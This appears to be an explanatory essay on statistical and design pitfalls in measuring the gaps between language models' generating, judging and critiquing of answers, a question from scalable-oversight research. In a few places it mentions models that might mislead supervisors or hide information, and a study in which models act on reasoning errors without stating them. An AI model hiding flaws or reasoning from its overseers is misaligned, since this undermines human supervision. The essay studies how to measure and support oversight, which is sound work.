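# Statistical and design pitfalls in measuring the gaps between generating, judging and critiquing answers

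## Three abilities and the gaps between them

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text in reply to a prompt. The same model can act as a *generator*, which writes an answer to a question, a *discriminator* or *verifier*, which judges whether a given answer is good, or a *critic*, which states in words what is wrong with an answer. A model may be better at some of these jobs than others, so researchers who study how people can supervise AI systems measure the gaps between the three abilities. They repeat the measurement on models of different sizes to learn whether AI help with checking will keep up as models improve.

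The idea that checking an answer is easier than producing one is older than language models. Psychologists distinguish recognising a fact from recalling it, and computer scientists distinguish checking a solution from finding one (the P versus NP problem). *The Future of Facts* (2026), a study of the gap on factual questions, connects language models to these earlier distinctions. It also cites work in which models were better at generating answers than at verifying them, so researchers need to measure both the direction and the size of the gap.

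### One summary and its flaw

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the three abilities with the task of summarising a short story's setting. The narrator recalls life with a quiet king who gives no orders and does whatever needs doing himself, and at the end thanks him by name as "Minecraft Steve."

The summary described a good king and a child narrator in a medieval kingdom, but left out that the kingdom belongs to a video game. Writing the summary is generation. Discrimination is answering "yes" when asked whether the summary has a flaw, without having to give a reason. The critique was one sentence: "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game."

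A reader who has that sentence can check the end of the story and confirm the flaw in seconds. If they have only the yes, they must search for the flaw themselves and may well settle on something harmless, such as whether a king who gives no orders counts as "active".

Correctly judging an answer as flawed does not prove that the model detected the flaw. Saunders and colleagues suggested that their discriminator might recognise the writing styles of particular human labelers and use them to predict which answers are flawed, since some labelers may write flawed answers more often. This would improve its verdicts without helping it write critiques. The gap between judging and critiquing may therefore come partly from such predictions, and only partly from flaws that the model detects but fails to describe.

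### Why the gaps matter

Developers train many models on human ratings of their outputs, which works only while people can tell good outputs from bad ones. On harder tasks, people may need help from other AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) gave the standard example of a person who struggles to find a bug in a large body of code but can check it far more easily once a model has pointed to the line and described the input that triggers it. If a model can tell that an answer is bad but cannot say why, its critiques will not help the human evaluator. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) adds that this problem matters most when supervising models that might try to mislead people or hide information.

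Some evidence suggests that critiques help people find flaws. Saunders and colleagues reported that when labelers reviewed summaries that other people had written to be subtly misleading, those who saw eight model-written critiques found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without help. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described a less conclusive trial in which people judged whether programs were correct. Those with a critic's help did better on average, but the error bars were too wide to rule out chance.

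In a discussion they marked as highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues considered why critiques are needed if a model could be trained directly on a good discriminator's verdicts. Part of their answer is that a discriminator trained on human labels will miss what the labelers missed. If no human has noticed a common security hole, no label marks it, and the discriminator will pass code that contains it. A critic might still raise it, because the critic only has to predict that a person would accept the point once shown. They also worried about critics that are weaker than generators, since training against such a critic would reward answers that look good to people without being good.

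The same questions now arise in daily engineering. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI code reviewer that by October 2025 handled more than 100,000 external code changes a day. The reviewer and the code writer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so the team expected both to improve in parallel. They wanted to know whether checking keeps a real advantage, but wrote that there is "no clean direct measurement of this" and used proxies instead. One proxy was how often a comment from the reviewer led the author to change the code. This happened for 46% of comments on changes written entirely by the model and 53% of comments on changes written by humans. It is hard to tell from these percentages whether the difference reflects the reviewer's ability or only the two kinds of code and their authors.

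A model can reach the right answer without openly correcting an error in its reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the written reasoning of four open models. On grade-school maths problems, the three DeepSeek-R1 models gave the right final answer in 55% to 78% of cases although the error still stood in their reasoning, and openly corrected it in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, a smaller model from another family, made open corrections in 42.7% of cases.

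Phan and colleagues read the silent recoveries as a hidden ability to detect errors. But the model may instead be ignoring its reasoning and solving the problem again when it writes the final answer. They tested this by hiding the question, and the pattern persisted. In ordinary runs, however, without planted errors, silent recovery occurred in at most 1.9% of cases. They also didn't ask the models for a verdict or a critique, so the experiment measures none of the gaps below. The results do make it plausible that a model can act on an error without mentioning it.

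### The 2022 procedure

The three abilities are hard to compare because they produce different things: a text, a yes or no, and a critique. Saunders and colleagues measured all three by the quality of an answer. They used *best-of-N*, which means drawing N answers to one question and keeping the one that a judge rates best. A better judge picks better answers. For their main results, they set N to 2 and used the following procedure.

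1. The model writes an answer to each question. The average quality of a single answer is **G**.
2. The model writes two answers to the same question. As discriminator, it gives each a probability of containing a flaw, and the experimenters keep the answer with the lower probability. The average quality of the kept answers is **D**.
3. Again starting from two answers, the model writes a critique of each, and it must produce one even when the answer is perfect. A human decides whether each critique is valid and how severe a flaw it identifies. The experimenters keep the answer that comes off better. The average quality of the kept answers is **C**.

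The gaps are differences between these averages. The *GD gap* is D − G, the amount by which discrimination exceeds generation. The *GC gap* is C − G, and the *CD gap* is D − C, the amount by which discrimination exceeds critique. The GD gap is therefore the sum of the other two, so if it stays constant while the GC gap grows, the CD gap must shrink by the same amount.

A GD or GC gap is negative only if the judge does worse than chance, because picking at random between two answers leaves average quality unchanged. The size of the gap depends on the task. Saunders and colleagues gave the example of a hash function, which is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Computing a hash may show no GD gap, while inverting one may show a large gap. They expected discrimination to match or exceed critique in most cases, because recognising something does not require explaining it. For example, people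 easily tell cats from dogs but would struggle to say what in a given photograph rules out a dog. They had no firm expectation for the GC gap.

C depends partly on human work, however. The model can raise a doubtful objection and leave the human to reject it, while the discriminator gets no such help. Saunders and colleagues acknowledged that C therefore includes some search against the correct answer, which could make the CD gap negative, but they also regarded this help as a real benefit of keeping a person involved. In a variant, they replaced the human's judgement with the model's own estimate of whether its critique was helpful, which brings C closer to what D measures.

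Most of their main results come from topic-based summarization, in which a model summarizes one aspect of a passage, as in the Minecraft example. Their dataset had over 6,000 questions with summaries, on more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. Human labelers supplied the *ground truth*, the labels that researchers take as correct when they score answers, verdicts and critiques. According to the paper, these labelers miss flaws.

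Four synthetic tasks avoided that problem, because a program could check every answer and every critique exactly:

- adding two six-digit numbers, where a critique names a wrong digit and gives the right one
- finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula (3-SAT), where a critique names a clause that fails
- putting a list of words in alphabetical order, where a critique names a missing or extra word, or two neighbours in the wrong order
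- answering several multiple-choice questions about a text (from a dataset called RACE), where a critique names a wrong answer and corrects it

All these experiments used five models with different pre-training data. This made parameter counts a poor measure of scale, so the paper defines "model scale" by loss, which is how badly a model predicts held-out human demonstrations after fine-tuning. Lower loss counts as larger scale. Each summarization model learned to answer, judge and critique in one joint training run, so that any knowledge it used to generate answers should also have been available when it critiqued them. The training only imitated human demonstrations, with no reinforcement learning. The quality measure for summaries was a rating from 1 to 7, the share of answers in which labelers found no flaw, or a *win rate*, which is the share of comparisons that the kept answer wins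 against an ordinary single answer, with a tie counting as half. The CD gap on summaries showed no clear trend with scale.

### Later measures: rates, gains and a second kind of gap

More recent work mostly drops the critic and studies generators and verifiers on questions with known answers. The generator's accuracy, also called its pass rate, is *p*. For a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer, the *true positive rate*, *t*, is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and the *false positive rate*, *f*, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The *error detection rate*, 1 − *f*, is the share of wrong answers that it rejects. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), like many other papers, calls this the true negative rate.

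Neither *t* nor *f* means much alone, since a verifier that accepts everything has a perfect *t*. Their difference, *J* = *t* − *f*, measures *discriminating skill*. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends this measure for comparing AI judges, using its older name from diagnostic testing, Youden's J. It is one for a perfect verifier, zero for one that guesses, and negative for one that would do better with every verdict reversed. Ordinary accuracy has no fixed value for a verifier without skill. If 60% of the answers are correct, a verifier that accepts everything is 60% accurate, but its *J* is zero. Changing the proportion of correct answers in the test does not change *J*, provided the correct and incorrect answers each stay as hard to judge as before. Some papers report balanced accuracy, the average of *t* and 1 − *f*, which equals (*J* + 1)/2 and so gives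 the same information.

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the measure now called the *generation-verification gap*. They drew 128 answers to each question, had a model score every answer, and discarded those below a threshold. The gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. The definition also covers schemes that give high-scoring answers more weight instead of discarding the rest, and the generator and verifier can be different models.

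They then pointed out that a generator that is already right 99% of the time cannot gain more than one percentage point, and that its few remaining errors are probably subtle. So they added a *relative gap*, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement on that question, then averages over questions. If filtering raises accuracy on a question from *p* to *q*, that question contributes (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*).

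Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, used a close relative called *verifier gain*. They imagined drawing answers again and again until the verifier accepts one. In the long run the accuracy of the accepted answer equals the verifier's *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct, and verifier gain is precision minus the generator's accuracy. In the notation above,

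precision = *pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

This quantity is appealing because a single round of verdicts is enough to estimate it. Zhou and colleagues measured nearly the same thing, which they called "verification gain", but they computed the accuracy of the accepted answers separately for each question before averaging. When a verifier rejected every answer to a question, they used the generator's unfiltered accuracy.

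*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a looser definition, under which the gap is positive whenever an answer selected from several beats a single answer on average, even if the selection is a simple majority vote among the model's own answers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) defines the gap in the opposite direction, as the share of questions with at least one correct answer among the K drawn, minus the share on which the verifier selects a correct one. A large gap therefore means that the verifier often misses correct answers that were available, and a perfect verifier has a gap of zero.

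### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose the generator answers each question correctly with probability 0.6, and a perfect judge picks between two independent answers. The judge fails only when both answers are wrong, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Best-of-2 accuracy is therefore 0.84, and the GD gap is 0.84 − 0.60 = 0.24. When answers are either right or wrong, Saunders and colleagues' formula for the win rate is (1 + gap)/2, which here is 0.62.

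An imperfect judge might have *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.3, so that *J* = 0.5. Its verdicts matter only when one answer is right and the other wrong, which happens in 48% of pairs. If it judges the two answers independently and flips a coin when it gives both the same verdict, it picks the right one 75% of the time, or (1 + *J*)/2. Best-of-2 accuracy is then 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.72. Under these assumptions, the best-of-2 gap is *p*(1 − *p*)*J*.

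The same judge gets a different score when it is used to filter answers. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 48 of the 60 correct ones and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 60 it accepts, 48 are correct, so its precision is 48/60 = 0.80 and its verifier gain is 0.20. The table also includes a judge that flips a coin for every verdict.

| Illustration, *p* = 0.6 on every question | Perfect judge | *t* = 0.8, *f* = 0.3 | Coin flip |
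|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating skill *J* | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Best-of-2 accuracy | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| GD gap (best-of-2) | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Win rate against a single answer | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Generation-verification gap, or verifier gain | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Relative gap | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Gap as Saad-Falcon and colleagues define it, K = 2 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

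A perfect judge thus has a gap of 0.24, 0.40, 1.00 or zero, depending on the definition. The gaps reported in two papers may not be comparable, and may even differ in direction.

The table also uses the same generator in every column, with the same accuracy on every question, so only the judge changes. A real study cannot hold the generator fixed in this way. When researchers move from a small model to a large one, the answers change along with the judge. Fewer are wrong, the wrong ones may be of a different kind, and the questions that still separate good answers from bad may be different. A plot of the gap against model scale combines all these changes in one line, so a rise, a fall or a flat line may not reflect what happened to any single ability.

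## Choosing a measure on which the three abilities can be compared

Subtracting one accuracy from another can give a misleading measure of the gap between two abilities, because a model that knows nothing may score higher on one task than on the other. Such a model would score close to zero when answering questions but could score 50% or more when judging answers. If a model answers 60% of questions correctly and gives the right verdict on 75% of answers, the 15-point difference does not by itself show that it is better at judging.

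### What guessing earns

Random guessing almost never gives the right answer to an open question, such as the sum of two long numbers, but it gives the right verdict on an answer half the time. When correct and wrong answers are unequal in number, a verifier can do better than that by always giving whichever verdict is more often right. Larger models usually write more correct answers, so their accuracy in judging their own answers can rise with scale even if they get no better at telling right from wrong.

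Random guessing scores 25% on multiple choice with four options, but the floor may be higher because a model can sometimes pick the correct option without using the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options and a chance level of 10%.

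They also tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B, on hard maths problems in two formats. It answered about 52% correctly when it saw only the question. It scored about 50% when it judged the options one at a time and earned credit only for accepting the right one and rejecting all the others. The gap between these scores is near zero, but the model often passed a question in one format and failed it in the other. Question-by-question agreement between the formats was only 0.43, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

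### One sensitivity, several accuracies

Two tests with the same floor can still differ in difficulty. Psychologists handle this with signal detection theory, which they first applied to perception. *Signal Detection Theory* (Landy) describes an observer whose evidence is a single noisy number, higher on average when a signal is present. The observer says yes when the number exceeds a *criterion*. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, is the distance between the average evidence with and without a signal, in standard deviations. The best criterion depends on how common signals are and how bad each kind of mistake is, so the same observer can give very different answers at the same sensitivity.

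For a verifier, the signal is a correct answer. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give an example with *d*′ = 2 and a lenient criterion, in which the observer says yes to 93% of signals and 31% of non-signals. With equal numbers of each, accuracy is 81%. Moving the criterion to the neutral point raises accuracy to Φ(*d*′/2), or 84%, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the observer instead sees one signal and one non-signal together and has to say which is which, the same model predicts an accuracy of Φ(*d*′/√2), or 92%. A pairwise choice uses two pieces of evidence and doesn't depend on where a yes/no criterion is set.

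A study that tested one ability with yes/no verdicts and another with pairwise choices could therefore find a gap of eight points or more even when sensitivity is identical. Discriminating skill *J*, the difference between the two yes rates, also changes with the criterion. It is 0.62 with the lenient criterion and 0.68 with the neutral one, and Stanislaw and Todorov count it among the measures that mix sensitivity with bias.

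The √2 conversion assumes that the evidence is normally distributed and equally noisy in both cases. Langley (2006), in *d' is not appropriate for contrasting yes-no and forced-choice recognition*, tested the conversion in three experiments under conditions that should have suited it, and it failed in all three. Testing both abilities in the same format is safer than converting between formats afterwards.

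### Steps solved and steps verified

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked whether verifying a solution is easier than producing it. They took 80 problems from recent mathematics olympiads and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. Mathematicians marked every step of 200 solutions, counting a step as wrong if it rested on an earlier mistake. They judged 1,080 of the 1,860 steps (58%) correct.

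Each of the three models also judged the steps of its own solutions. For every solution, Pandit and colleagues compared the *solve rate*, the share of steps the mathematicians marked correct, with the *verification rate*, the share of steps on which the model's verdict matched the mathematicians'. The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems. Pandit and colleagues concluded that verifying tends to be easier than solving, and that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the best generators.

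But a verifier that accepts every step is right about each correct step and wrong about each incorrect one, so its verification rate equals the solve rate exactly. The solve rate is thus also the score of a verifier that does no checking. If *s* is the solve rate, then

verification rate − *s* = (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*) − *s*(1 − *t*).

The right-hand side is the share of all steps that are errors the verifier caught, minus the share that are correct steps it wrongly rejected. A positive difference shows some real checking, but possibly very little. A verifier that accepts 99% of correct steps and 95% of wrong ones would score about 60% on the whole set, two points above the solve rate. Flipping a coin would score above the solve rate on any solution with more wrong steps than right ones.

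The paper's main results avoid the problem by using balanced accuracy. They cover each verifier's verdicts on all the solutions, including those by other models. The paper gives both the arithmetic and the harmonic mean of *t* and 1 − *f*, from which readers can work out the two rates and the ordinary accuracy.

| Verifier, all 1,860 steps | Balanced accuracy | *t* | 1 − *f* | *J* | Ordinary accuracy |
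|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 0.94 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 0.97 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 75% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 54.3% | 0.98 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 61% |
| Accepts everything | 50.0% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 58% |

Llama-3.3-70B missed nine errors in ten, yet its ordinary accuracy was above 58%. Like the other weaker verifiers among the 29 tested, it marked nearly every step as correct. The ranking of the verifiers roughly followed their ability to solve hard problems, so Pandit and colleagues suggested that some solving ability may be needed for verifying. That gives some reason to doubt that weaker models can check stronger ones. The strong results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are much better evidence of real checking than the comparison with the solve rate.

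The right baseline for a verifier is sometimes to reject everything rather than accept everything. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were free of errors. A verifier that judges whole solutions would be 94% accurate if it rejected all 72.

### Correcting for chance

*The Future of Facts* handles both cases by subtracting the accuracy of the better constant strategy. If a share α of the candidate answers is wrong, the corrected score is accuracy − max(α, 1 − α). With 10% wrong answers, a verifier needs more than 90% accuracy to score above zero. The experiments use equal numbers of right and wrong candidates, so the corrected score equals *J*/2.

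This correction aligns the chance-level scores for generation and verification, but not the maximum scores. With balanced candidates, a perfect verifier scores 0.5, while a perfect generator scores 1. This affects which ability comes out ahead in one of the paper's own examples. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. It accepted 80% of correct final scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.84 and a *J* of 0.68. Subtracting generation accuracy from balanced accuracy puts verification ahead by 0.34. The corrected verification score is also 0.34, which is 0.16 below the generation score. Using *J* as the verification score instead puts verification ahead by 0.18.

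*The Future of Facts* applies the same figures to a case where one person proposes the right score and another a wrong one. The model accepts only the right score 70% of the time, only the wrong score 2.4% of the time, and both or neither in the remaining cases. This is useful to the two people, but one of them has already supplied the right answer, which a generator has to find without help.

Critique scores also need a baseline, which depends on whose answers the model critiques. *RealCritic* (2025) compares a model's score when it critiques its own solutions with its score when it solves the problems directly. When the solutions come from other models, the baseline is 50%. Two of the models tested averaged 55.1% and 65.6% on other models' solutions, but the weaker one fell below the baseline on five of the eight test sets, scoring between 30.5% and 49.8%.

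### Why best-of-N gives a common scale

Best-of-N avoids these corrections because it scores the answer that the verdict selects, not the verdict itself. A judge with no skill therefore leaves quality at G, whatever the base rate. If GPT 5.4 had a probability *p* = 0.5 of answering each game correctly, and its own mistakes were as easy to reject as the supplied ones, best-of-2 would raise its accuracy by *p*(1 − *p*)*J* = 0.17, from 0.50 to 0.67.

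Saunders and colleagues gave calibration as one reason for their choice. All their discriminators trained on the same set of answers, but labelers judged under 15% of the worst model's summaries flawless, and over 30% of the best model's. A discriminator that overestimates how often answers are flawed would lose accuracy on yes/no verdicts. In best-of-N it only has to rank answers, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the ranking. The answers are also all to the same question, so recognising which questions are hard doesn't improve the discriminator's score.

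Best-of-2 selection is a pairwise choice. As *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* explains, an observer who compares two stimuli needs no fixed criterion, and the probability of a correct choice is the area under the ROC curve, which plots *t* against *f* for every possible criterion. If *A* is that area for answers to the same question, the best-of-2 gap is *p*(1 − *p*)(2*A* − 1). For a judge that gives only yes or no, 2*A* − 1 is *J*. With *p* = 0.6 and *d*′ = 2, ranking by probabilities gives a gap of 0.20, and ranking by yes/no verdicts gives at most 0.16. Anyone comparing two studies should check whether the discriminator in each supplied probabilities or yes/no verdicts.

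Saunders and colleagues also reported win rates, because these put G at 0.5 for every model size. To derive their formula for right-or-wrong answers, let *X* be 1 if the kept answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *Y* be the same for the single answer it competes with. The comparison is worth 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss, which is always (1 + *X* − *Y*)/2. Averaging over comparisons gives

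win rate = (1 + ACC − ACC_G)/2,

where ACC is the accuracy of the kept answers and ACC_G that of the generator.

For answers that differ in quality by degrees, the paper gives an upper limit of 1 − 1/(2N) on the win rate. Suppose a perfect judge keeps the best of N answers, and the competitor is picked at random from the same N. With probability 1/N the competitor is the kept answer, and the result is a tie, which counts as half a win. Otherwise the competitor loses. The win rate is therefore (1 − 1/N) + ½ × 1/N = 1 − 1/(2N), or 75% for N = 2. If the competitor is a fresh answer, it is the best of all N + 1 with probability 1/(N + 1), so a perfect judge's win rate is only N/(N + 1), or 67% for N = 2. On right-or-wrong tasks ties are common, and the limit for N = 2 is 62.5% even at the most favourable generator accuracy. A win rate of 60% may be close to a perfect judge's or far below it,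 depending on the task and the competitor.

### An early test on a shared scale

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, used the same idea to test whether models were better at choosing among their own answers than at writing them. A model wrote several answers to each question. The generation score was the quality of an answer picked at random, and the discrimination score was the quality of the answer the model chose after seeing them all. Both scores come from the same candidates, so they have the same minimum and maximum.

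They tested 14 models, from LLaMA-2 7B to GPT-4-turbo, on maths problems, trivia, instruction following and questions that invite common misconceptions. By their count, discrimination was significantly better than generation in only 2 of 56 experiments, both on trivia. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 56.4% for LLaMA-2 70B and from 67.1% to 69.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo. On average, discrimination lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on maths and 1.0 on trivia. More examples in the prompt did not reliably help. The discrimination score minus the generation score tended to be higher for stronger models, and for the strongest it was slightly positive on nearly every task.

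These results are dated, and they need careful interpretation even as evidence about models of their time. The hypothesis under test was that discrimination is no better than generation, and failing to reject it does not establish it. The difference can also be small because the candidates are all right or all wrong, in which case choosing between them cannot affect the score. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the wrong candidates with easier ones, such as the answer to an unrelated trivia question, the discrimination advantage grew, on trivia by a large margin. The models could therefore tell good answers from these easier bad ones, but not from their own mistakes.

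LLaMA-2 7B's drop from 37.1% to 20.2% on trivia is harder to explain by weak discrimination alone, because choosing at random would have kept its score near 37%. Part of the drop may come from the scoring rule, which gave the model the score of its worst candidate whenever it failed to name a valid option. Such failures were rare on average, often below 5%, but the paper gives no separate explanation for this model. A negative gap is a good reason to check the raw outputs before drawing conclusions about ability.

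### The critic's extra help

C is on the same scale as G and D, but it includes the human check of each critique. On a task with right and wrong answers, no critique of a correct answer is valid, so a perfect check rejects every such critique, and the critic's false alarms don't lower C. If its critiques are valid for a share *h* of the wrong answers, the critic then selects answers like a verifier with *t* = 1 and *J* = *h*.

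Suppose a model, acting as a critic, finds a valid flaw in 60% of wrong answers. As a discriminator, it rejects 60% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones, so its *J* is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. With *p* = 0.6, the GC gap is 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 and the GD gap is 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096. The CD gap is therefore 0.096 − 0.144 = −0.048, even though the model detects errors equally often in both roles.

More critiques widen the advantage. If a six-digit answer has one wrong digit, a critic that picks a digit at random and works out its correct value finds the error one time in six. If the check covers eight independent critiques, at least one finds the error 77% of the time, even though the critic cannot identify which answers are wrong.

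Saunders and colleagues found negative CD gaps on simple tasks. Their main text lists addition and the multiple-choice reading task (RACE), and the appendix adds putting words in alphabetical order. The gap was positive on summaries and on the logic task, 3-SAT. They attributed the negative gaps to the check, which was done by a program instead of a person. They suspected that the discriminator would do better than the critiques if the model had to judge its own critiques, but did not test this.

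They did try other versions of C on summaries, varying the number of critiques and the amount of human help. The model's *helpfulness score* is its estimated probability that a critique is valid and useful.

| Version | Critiques per answer | How an answer gets its rating |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | A person rates the critique's validity and severity |
| C_8 | 8 | The model picks the most helpful critique and a person rates it |
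| C_h8 | 8 | A person sees all eight and the most severe valid one counts |
| C_m | 1 | The model's helpfulness score for the critique |
| C_m8 | 8 | The helpfulness score of the critique that the model picks |

C_8 selected better summaries than C, and C_h8 did better than C_8 but still seemed to fall short of the discriminator. This fairly strongly supports a positive CD gap on summaries, because C_h8 gives the critic eight attempts and a person to sort them. The versions without a person were noisier. C_m was about as good as C, which suggests that the human check added little on this task, and without a person, writing eight critiques instead of one brought no clear benefit. The helpfulness score is an imperfect substitute for a person's rating because it does not measure severity, and a valid critique can be trivial.

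Saunders and colleagues argued that the advantage from checking should shrink as models grow. Judging whether a critique is valid is much easier than finding a flaw, so a large enough model should predict the person's judgement almost perfectly, and C_m and C should converge. This is plausible, but the check can still distort trends across model sizes. If it helps small models a lot and large models hardly at all, C loses an advantage as models grow, and that alone makes the CD gap rise. This effect could have contributed to the rising CD gap they saw on RACE. On most of the other synthetic tasks the gap may have been falling, and there the effect would have made the fall look smaller. Reporting C_m next to C at every model size would show how much of the change comes from the check.

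### Equal compute for verdicts and critiques

The 2022 discriminator gave its verdict as a single probability, without writing anything first. The critic wrote a sentence or more, and in some versions eight of them. Saunders and colleagues noted that critique could overtake discrimination for this reason, either because writing out a flaw helps a model judge the answer or because the critic can search through more possibilities.

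They tested part of this on pairs of summaries, one honest and one written to mislead. Their largest model had to pick the honest one, either by giving a direct verdict or by writing N critiques of each summary and using the highest helpfulness score. Accuracy rose with more critiques but never matched that of the direct verdict, and seemed to be levelling off below it. Extra compute did not close the gap, though a helpfulness model that favours nit-picking over serious flaws may have limited the accuracy of the critique method.

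Accounting for compute also changed the conclusion when the model used critiques to revise its summaries. Revisions guided by well-chosen critiques were about as good as the best of eight fresh summaries, which took roughly the same compute. Revising eight times without critiques and keeping the best result seemed to work better than either. Comparing a critique-guided revision only with the original answer would credit the critique with gains that the model could have made without it.

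Verdicts also benefit from compute. When Pandit and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-20B, an open model, from low to high, the harmonic mean of its *t* and 1 − *f* rose from 59.7% to 70.9%. A majority vote over up to 16 low-effort verdicts brought no meaningful gain. Matching the number of words is therefore not enough to make a comparison fair, since the same budget can help a lot when used for longer reasoning and hardly at all when used for repeated votes. A verifier that reasons at length may also state the flaw before giving its verdict. Its score then partly measures critique, so a study of the CD gap should report D both with and without written reasoning.

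## Ceilings, floors and the choice between absolute and relative gaps

The gap between generation and judging depends on the generator's accuracy, even when both are measured on the same scale. When nearly all answers are right, or nearly all are wrong, even a very good judge can improve accuracy only slightly by choosing among them. The gap can therefore rise and then fall as models grow, even if judging skill never changes.

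### The gain from choosing between two answers

The formula given earlier for the best-of-2 gap, *p*(1 − *p*)*J*, holds for any judge that judges the two answers independently. Both answers are right with probability *p*², and exactly one is right with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*).

In a mixed pair, the judge accepts only the right answer with probability *t*(1 − *f*). It gives both answers the same verdict with probability *tf* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *f*), and a coin flip then picks the right one half the time. The judge's chance of picking the right answer is therefore

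*t*(1 − *f*) + ½[*tf* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *f*)] = (1 + *t* − *f*)/2 = (1 + *J*)/2.

The accuracy of the kept answer is

*p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × (1 + *J*)/2 = *p* + *p*(1 − *p*)*J*,

so the gain over a single answer is *p*(1 − *p*)*J*.

With *J* fixed at 0.4, the gap is 0.036 at *p* = 0.1, 0.10 at *p* = 0.5 and 0.036 at *p* = 0.9. A researcher who tested three model sizes with these accuracies would see the gap nearly triple and then fall back, even though the judge was equally skilled at every size. The gap can even shrink when judging improves. If *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while *J* rises from 0.4 to a perfect 1, the gap falls from 0.10 to 0.09.

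Win rates have the same problem. A perfect judge's win rate falls from 62.5% at *p* = 0.5 to 54.5% at *p* = 0.1 or 0.9.

Where the gap peaks depends on how many answers the judge can choose from. If each answer has probability *p* of being correct, a perfect judge choosing from N independent answers gains 1 − (1 − *p*)^N − *p* in accuracy. This gain is highest at *p* = 0.5 for N = 2 and at about *p* = 0.26 for N = 8. Two studies of the same models could therefore find the largest gap at different model sizes just because they used different values of N.

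The summaries in the 2022 study were on the rising side of the curve. If *p* is the share of flawless summaries, it was about 0.15 for the worst model and 0.30 for the best, and the GD gap would have widened by about 65% even if skill had stayed constant. Saunders and colleagues reported that the GD and GC gaps on summaries may have been increasing slightly, but such an increase is not evidence that the larger models were better judges or critics.

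### The gain from filtering

A verifier that filters answers instead of choosing between two of them produces a different curve. If *a* = *pt* + (1 − *p*)*f* is the share of answers it accepts, its precision is *pt*/*a* and the gain is

*pt*/*a* − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)*J*/*a*.

This is the best-of-2 gain divided by the acceptance rate. Dividing again by the room left for improvement, 1 − *p*, gives the relative gap, *pJ*/*a*. For a verifier with *t* = 0.8 and *f* = 0.4, the results are as follows.

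| Illustration, *t* = 0.8, *f* = 0.4, *J* = 0.4 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-2 gap | 0.036 | 0.100 | 0.036 |
| Best-of-2 gap divided by the room left | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Best-of-2 gap of a perfect judge | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Best-of-2 gap as a share of the perfect judge's | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Filtering gap | 0.082 | 0.167 | 0.047 |
| Relative filtering gap | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
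| Factor by which filtering multiplies the odds of a right answer | 2 | 2 | 2 |

As the generator improves, the absolute filtering gap rises and then falls, while the relative gap only rises. Dividing by the room left for improvement corrects for the ceiling, where a good generator leaves few errors to remove, but not for the floor, where wrong answers far outnumber right ones. Out of 100 answers at *p* = 0.1, the verifier accepts 8 right answers and 36 wrong ones. At *p* = 0.9, it accepts 72 right and 4 wrong. Its relative gap climbs from near zero towards *J*/*t* = 0.5 as *p* rises, although its verdicts are no more reliable. This matters for interpreting the finding by Song and colleagues that the relative gap rises with training compute and the absolute gap does not.

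They also argued for the relative gap because the absolute gap was not positively correlated with the generator's accuracy. But a quantity that rises and then falls with accuracy can easily have a correlation near zero, so the lack of a positive correlation is a reason to distrust the absolute gap but does not support the relative one.

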